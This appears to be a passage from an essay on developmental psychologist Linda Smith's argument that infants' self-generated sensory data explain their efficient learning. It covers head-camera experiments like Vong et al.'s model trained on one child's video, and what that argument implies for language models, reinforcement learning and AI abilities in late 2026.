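The best-known experiment of this kind came from New York University. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on video from a head camera that a boy called Sam wore from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours they used, about 1 per cent of his waking life in that period, yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

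Their model has two parts, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. The training program adjusted both parts so that the lists for a frame and an utterance became more alike if the two had occurred together, and less alike if they had not. Nobody labeled which word went with which object. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the list for the word gradually becomes similar to the lists for images of balls. In the test, the researchers gave the model a word and four images, and took the image whose list was most similar to the word's as its answer.

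On frames from Sam's own recordings, the model was right 61.6 per cent of the time for 22 words, where guessing would give 25 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of frames and utterances before training, the score fell to 26.7 per cent. CLIP, a model of similar design trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7 per cent. This test favoured Sam's model, which had been trained on the same child's recordings. On pictures of single objects against a white background, covering 64 words, Sam's model scored 34.7 per cent and CLIP scored 99.4 per cent.

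The model probably did poorly on new objects because it had not linked words to objects firmly enough to carry over to new examples. Sam's video had taught it enough to tell most of these objects apart, since a simple classifier trained on top of its unchanged image part, using labelled pictures of the new kind, scored 90.7 per cent. This fits Clerkin and Smith's account, in which infants build up a visual memory first and attach the name later. It does not fit one-shot learning, since Vong and colleagues estimate that the model needed between ten and a hundred natural pairings for each word it learned.

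In Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, Smith called the work "a real contribution" and "an elegant demonstration", but not sufficient evidence of what happens when a child learns language. The model's mistakes support her view. It did well on "sand" and "car" but no better than chance on "hand" and "room", which Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, said doesn't match the words children learn fastest. Older infants see hands very often, but hands look different each time, and the model generally did worse on things whose appearance varied a lot.

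In her *Nature* commentary on the experiment, Smith argued that an infant's words and images had led to efficient machine learning. She thought this pointed to the power of combining several kinds of input, and to statistics in everyday experience that engineers might exploit. The shuffling test supports the first point, because the model learned almost nothing once words and sights no longer matched. Testing the second would require training the same model on different experience, such as 61 hours of an adult's day with somebody talking about it. Vong and colleagues did not do this, so their result doesn't show whether an infant's experience is especially good to learn from or whether any small set of matched sights and words would do.

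### More home video

Michael Frank told the Santa Fe Institute that in his lab's recent work, performance "doesn't scale that well when you train on baby data", although Smith's view of infant data implies that more of it should produce a strong model. A child's home video shows the same truck over and over and the only dog in the house, and a model trained on it fails to recognise other dogs. Frank concluded that such data are harder for models to learn from than the usual kind.

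This does not contradict the experiment with lumpy training sets, which contained very many images of one dog but also images of many other dogs. Repetition may help when it is added to variety and hurt when it replaces variety. Frank's result is harder to reconcile with Smith's view that the data are AI's biggest failing. Children also see very few dogs, yet they recognise new ones. If a model trained on a child's images still does much worse than the child, either the recordings leave out something important or the child is a better learner.

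Other researchers have had more success. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) describes models trained on one child's head-camera video from 6 to 31 months. The models learned to recognise actions from a small number of labelled examples, which is about as close as this research has come to Smith's prediction. They also had "favorable data size scaling properties". Models trained on video recognised objects more accurately than models trained on still images from the same recordings, which supports Smith's view that the order of experience matters, at least over a few seconds. But a model can improve steadily with more data and still perform much worse than one trained on web images, so the scaling result and Frank's finding may both be right.

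Much of this work uses recordings from very few children. SAYCam, the collection that includes Sam's video, has recordings from only three. The 2025 version of BabyView, a newer collection, had more than 800 hours from 31 children, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026). *EgoBabyVLM* trained two kinds of model on BabyView, one that matches images with text, as Sam's model does, and one that generates text. An earlier project, BabyVLM-V2, used only the text-generating kind and trained it only on SAYCam. *EgoBabyVLM* treats it as established that models can learn links between words and objects from infants' recordings, but cites a 2025 paper by Vong and Lake for the remaining questions about how robust and general this learning is.

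### Data made for another learner

At the Santa Fe workshop in 2022, Smith said that all these experiments share a limit: a model that receives recorded infant data does not generate data suited to its own state of learning. How much Sam's video shows a ball depends on what Sam wanted at the time. A network trained on the video keeps receiving images of balls even if it has already learned "ball", and if it is still failing at "hand", it can't hold up a hand for a better look.

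Recordings keep part of the benefit of a child's choices, as the networks that learned from toddlers' close-up views showed. Smith accepts this, saying on the podcast that "you get a lot by observing, but the doing is clearly important". But the 2018 prediction left out the doing, since it had engineers simply feed images to a machine.

The limit also makes her theory harder to test. Frank's poor results with home video don't refute it, because his models could not move around and choose what to see. For the same reason, good results with recordings can't confirm that learners gain from generating their own data. Confirming that would require a network that acts, for example by choosing its own views in a simulated house, and a second network that trains on the first one's recordings. The second would have to start from different random numbers, or it would learn the same things. If the first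 network did better on average over many such pairs, the images could not explain the difference, because both networks would have trained on the same ones.

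## What the argument implies about language models and understanding

Smith's evidence comes from children and small vision models, but journalists and podcast hosts have brought her remarks into discussions of what large language models lack. Her bluntest comment on those models, "These models just predict", dates from May 2024 and appears in *Baby Steps* (Whang, 2024), a second reprint of the *New York Times* article that The Star carried. She had just said that what people are trying to learn is deeply related to the data they get, and she went on to say that the models take whatever they are given and make the next best step. Her complaint is therefore about where the data come from. The article also calls people "intentional animals" and neural networks "mere data receptacles", but those phrases are Whang's.

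Smith does not rule out a role for prediction in how children learn. At the 2022 Santa Fe workshop, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asked her about predictive coding, the theory that brains constantly predict their input and learn from their errors. According to Millhouse and colleagues, Smith replied that it was probably correct only at a fairly high level of abstraction. She added that theories built on a single motive for learning had proved too simple. Curiosity helps, but children also return to familiar things, which strengthens what they have learned and keeps them from forgetting it.

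Mitchell also co-hosted the Santa Fe Institute podcast, where Smith said in answer to her that she did not think AI lacked anything more fundamental than better data. Smith wanted those data to be "raw", meaning free of other people's interpretations, such as prejudiced views about who should get a mortgage or the worst websites' idea of how a woman should look. She also objected that much of the web is wrong or odd, and asked, "Would you educate your kid by scraping off the web?" The other host, Abha Eli Phoboo, suggested that machines might gain "a better understanding of the world" from better-structured data and direct interaction.

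The podcast, Whang's article and the summary of her workshop talk contain no direct statement by Smith on whether LLMs understand. Her Cognitive Development Lab lists about a dozen other interviews and recorded talks, so she may have addressed the question elsewhere.

The criticism Smith published with Hadar Karmazyn-Raz in 2022 is narrower and concerns what they call innovative generalization. Their example is a one-year-old who was given a stuffed elephant with felt cups on its feet. He treated the cups as shoes and compared them with his own, and later took cups out of a cupboard and put them on his feet. Smith and Karmazyn-Raz doubted that an algorithm trained on sorted examples of shoes could find a substitute for shoes after a flood or fire. This doubt applies better to an image classifier than to an LLM. An LLM can easily suggest wrapping one's feet in cloth, though perhaps only because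 people have written such advice down. Smith and Karmazyn-Raz also called their own ideas "empirically and computationally underdetermined".

### Three separate claims

Smith's remarks could be taken to support at least three claims: that better data would make models learn more efficiently, that a learner must generate its own data, and that understanding requires a body. She clearly holds the first. The experiments with infant video modestly support it, since the order of the images and the close-up views both helped networks learn.

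At a workshop, Smith accepted that recorded infant data had improved machine learning, but she distinguished this improvement from having a general learning system, which uses its own behaviour to produce useful data in whatever situation it is in. On this view, a learner that can't act depends on others to supply its data, though it may still learn a great deal.

The third claim comes from other people, such as the philosopher Lisa Miracchi, who argued at the same workshop that many mental states have meaning only because an animal can keep adjusting its internal workings to its surroundings. Smith's theses there were about how the body determines which data an infant can get during development. One can accept this and still think that the body contributes nothing more once the data have arrived.

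Another philosopher, Kenneth Aizawa, defended that distinction with the case of patients given drugs that block signals from nerves to muscles. They can't move, but they stay conscious and their thinking is largely unaffected. A member of the audience added that people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, have written books by blinking. These cases show that thinking can continue with very little bodily action. They don't show that anyone could learn without a body, because these people learned about the world through their bodies before they were paralysed.

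Smith's answer to Mitchell is also evidence that she doesn't make the third claim. If understanding required a body, the lack of one would be a more fundamental problem than the data. She wants sensory data, but cameras, microphones and touch sensors can record it without being part of anything like a human body.

### How a model learned and what it learned

An LLM trains on vastly more words than a child hears. This gap is evidence about how each learns, but we have to test both to find out what they have learned. Similarly, if two students pass the same difficult exam, one after a month of study and the other after ten years, the second is a much less efficient learner, but those ten years are no evidence that she now understands the subject less well.

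Some philosophers would reply that a learner's history partly determines what its thoughts are about. Millhouse and colleagues illustrate this with two species of frog whose brains respond alike to small dark moving shapes. One species lives among flies and the other among ants. Nothing inside either brain determines whether the signal means "fly" or "ant", so one has to look at where the frogs live and how they evolved. If this is right, an LLM's words might lack the meanings ours have because the model never had the right contact with the things they name. But that argument depends on the kind of contact rather than the amount of training, since a frog that needed a thousand times more flies to learn the same response would still be detecting flies.

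The size of the training set does matter when interpreting a test, because a set that includes almost everything written may include the answers. Michael Frank gave the example of the Sally-Anne task, which tests whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. Sally puts a ball somewhere and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look. ChatGPT could solve the standard version, but at first changing the names was enough to make LLMs fail. Later models could handle such changes, so researchers wrote new puzzles, for instance about why a social blunder was embarrassing. Frank wants such tests to include control conditions, as experiments with children do, so that researchers can tell why a model gave its answer.

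Another method is to look inside the model. The linguist Christopher Potts told the workshop that his group had identified activity in language models such as BERT, an early one from Google, corresponding to particular conditions in the input. The group then found that, in several important cases, these internal states affected one another in the same way as the conditions they stood for. Miracchi doubted that one can interpret such activity without considering how the network is connected to its surroundings. They disagree about what understanding consists of, and Smith's measurements of infant experience cannot settle that.

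### What language can supply

The success of models trained on text is an obvious objection to the idea that learning requires sensory data. Frank credits these models with grammar and communicative behaviour, including some of the reasoning about other people's goals that psychologists look for in children. He finds this astonishing because the models begin by only predicting words, whereas a six-month-old communicates well before it has any language. When asked, in effect, whether the models fundamentally understand human beings, he said he didn't know and that it would be "pretty tough to demonstrate".

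A defender of Smith can point out that this behaviour appeared only after some 500 billion words of input. In 2024, Frank also thought that models needed much more text to learn aspects of meaning tied to the physical world than to learn grammar. Both points support the claim about efficiency, but they don't show that some things can never be learned from text.

At the workshop, Arthur Glenberg and Cameron Jones presented a test of whether language models know what objects can be used for. In a typical item, Tom is tired of blowing on the coals and grabs either a rock or a newspaper to fan the flames. BERT, its relative RoBERTa and GPT-3 all struggled, although GPT-3 did best. Smith suggested training such models on the language parents use with their children, which might give a better idea of what can be learned from language. She noted that language especially helps children with disabilities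 such as blindness and can substantially compensate for what they lack. The computer scientist Percy Liang similarly noted that blind children often learn to use colour words surprisingly well.

Unlike an LLM, however, a blind child can feel a newspaper bend and hear it flap, and has someone to ask about the colour of the fire. Language fills in for one sense in a child who has the others, which leaves open how well it can fill in for all of them at once. Smith's proposal would be a good way to investigate this, but Frank wrote in 2023 that CHILDES, the best collection of transcribed conversations with children, was too small to train an LLM.

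Her contrast between raw data and the web also needs qualifying, because a baby's experience is selective too. In the podcast, she said that by three months, babies who live among one ethnic group become better at recognising and telling apart faces from that group. Caregivers also affect what babies see, as Smith notes in Indiana University's *The massive scale of daily-life input*. A model trained on one household's video would be limited by what that household's video shows, however accurate the camera.

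The best reply is that there are two kinds of bias. A child who has met few kinds of faces has a narrow sample of real faces, and meeting more people can correct it. A web page that ranks women by appearance presents somebody's judgement as a fact about women. But this defence covers only what the child sees and touches. When parents talk, the child also gets their interpretations, so the parental speech Smith proposed as training data would not be raw in her sense.

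### Models that learn from their own attempts

"Just predict" is a fair description of pretraining, but developers now also train models on the results of the models' own actions. In his 2023 paper, Frank discussed an early form of this, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. He called it "interaction training" and thought it was probably why ChatGPT responds appropriately in conversation. For mathematics and programming, software can often do the judging. In this method, called reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, the software checks which ones succeed, and training adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The adjusted model then makes different attempts, which provide new data.

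Smith did not discuss reinforcement learning in either interview, so any judgment about whether it meets her condition is an inference. The model does generate its own data, since it learns from its own attempts. It is less clear whether those data suit what it needs to learn next, as a child's do in Smith's account. The model's mistakes depend on what it can't yet do, but engineers choose the problems and decide what counts as success. They also decide how long the model works on algebra, whereas a toddler can move on when she tires of lids. Most of this training also consists of text and code, and it follows pretraining on trillions of words that the model did not choose.

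Robots can come closer. In *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration*, published in 2026, a robot learned to connect sentences with actions by exploring. At first it succeeded only with the exact pairs it had learned, but later it began to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Young children often go through the same two stages. The robot evidently still needed a slow stage of rote learning, even though it generated its own data.

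*Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society* gives a stronger argument for acting, which Smith did not make in these interviews. It says that LLMs learn correlations from text, while a learner that acts with a goal and sees the result experiences causation. A child who notices that the light comes on when her father is at the wall has seen only a correlation, but she can test it by pressing the switch herself.

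Text is full of reports of other people's interventions, such as laboratory results and repair manuals, so a passive reader can also learn about causes. But the reader can't test a guess that nobody has written about. A model that can run a program, change a line when it fails and run it again can test such guesses about software. So if the argument is right, it counts much less against models that also act than against models that only read.

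### Other explanations of the gap

Smith's diagnosis competes with theories that put more weight on the learner. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, thinks that "humans are intelligent from the start" and build more complex abilities on simple ones. In an article that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences published in November 2025, he described a competition to build machines with an infant's common sense. The MIT entry combined a neural network with a method that infers what an agent probably wants from what it does. The entry succeeded on 98 per cent of a series of tasks based on infant development. The method assumes that agents have goals and make plans, so the machine did not have to learn this from data. Its success shows that built-in assumptions can be very useful, although babies might acquire the same assumptions by learning.

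Built-in knowledge also can't explain everything that children learn quickly. *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data* points out that children learn to tie their shoes, take the bus and play soccer, and evolution can't have prepared them for taking the bus. They must also have a more general ability to learn, whether it comes from the brain's structure or, as Smith would expect, partly from earlier experience.

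A social explanation starts from the fact that babies want something from other people. Laura Schulz, a developmental psychologist at MIT, emphasises that children pursue their own goals and learn through rich interaction, adjusting what they communicate to what others know. Recent evidence comes from a study of infants in Britain and Singapore, which suggests that eye contact helps babies decide which words are worth learning (Dolan, 2026, *Eye contact may act as a learning "switch" for babies' brains*).

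This fits poorly with the toy-play experiments, in which one-year-olds rarely looked at their parents' faces, though a few well-timed glances could be enough. It also suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. If babies see and hear the same things with and without eye contact but learn more with it, something besides the content of the data is affecting their learning. Smith includes parents in her theory, but mainly as people who shape what the child sees and hears.

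In 2025, Caroline Rowland and her colleagues proposed the theory closest to Smith's, in the framework behind the 92,000-year estimate. They describe children as active learners who use all their senses and whose growing social, cognitive and motor skills keep creating new opportunities to learn. Smith could agree with all of this. But *Brains over Bots* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, attributes children's speed to how they learn from information, and Rowland suggests that AI researchers may need to redesign their machines "from the ground up". Smith, by contrast, told Mitchell that the answer was better data.

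The difference is smaller than it sounds, because in Smith's loop the learner also produces the data, so improving the data fully requires changing the learner. In her podcast answer, Smith makes the remedy sound simpler than her theory implies.

### Her remarks and the AI of late 2026

The title of Smith's 2023 paper described young humans as "much smarter than current AI", but that AI is now three years old. In November 2026, AIhub reported that Levent Alpöge had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the aid of an AI model. The hypothesis concerns a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Nobody had written down a proof for a model to memorise, so this is much better evidence of reasoning than a correct answer to a familiar exam question. The general claim that small children are smarter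 than AI can no longer be defended unless "smarter" means more efficient at learning.

Frank's own experience is consistent with this. In 2023 he wrote that LLMs still had systematic flaws in reasoning. By October 2026 he required an AI review of every paper before his lab submitted it, because current models routinely catch errors and overstated conclusions. "I am embarrassed by how much the agents catch that I have missed!" he wrote in *My lab's AI policies and norms* (2026), on his blog Babies Learning Language. He warned that some of their suggestions would be wrong, and he still does not allow AI-written text in the lab's papers. Even so, judging whether a conclusion goes beyond the evidence is much of what people ordinarily mean by understanding a paper.

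What these models can do is consistent with Smith's claim about data efficiency, because they still learn from far more text than any person could read. But their abilities count against treating that data gap as evidence that they can't understand. They also weaken an inference one might draw from the work of the MIT neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko, that training on language can't teach a model to reason. She found that the brain's language areas are inactive while people solve logic puzzles or read computer code, and that people with severe aphasia, a loss of language, can still think logically. This suggests that language and reasoning are largely separate in humans, but a machine need not separate them, and text contains many worked examples of reasoning to learn from.

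If Smith's argument is right, weaknesses should last longest in physical and visual reasoning. But the failures researchers have described in these areas are old by AI standards, and they don't show that the models of late 2026 have the same weaknesses. Glenberg and Jones tested GPT-3 and earlier models in 2022, and Frank said in 2024 that adding pictures had not cured mistakes about the physical world. At least a year before the MIT article appeared, Tenenbaum showed an audience a distorted image of the word "uncertainty", which an AI model had read as "CAPTCHA" while reporting high certainty.

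A proof about prime numbers doesn't show that the weaknesses have gone, either. A better test would be to show a current model pictures of new objects that nobody has written about, and ask which of them could fan a fire or serve as a shoe. Toddlers could try the shoe question too.
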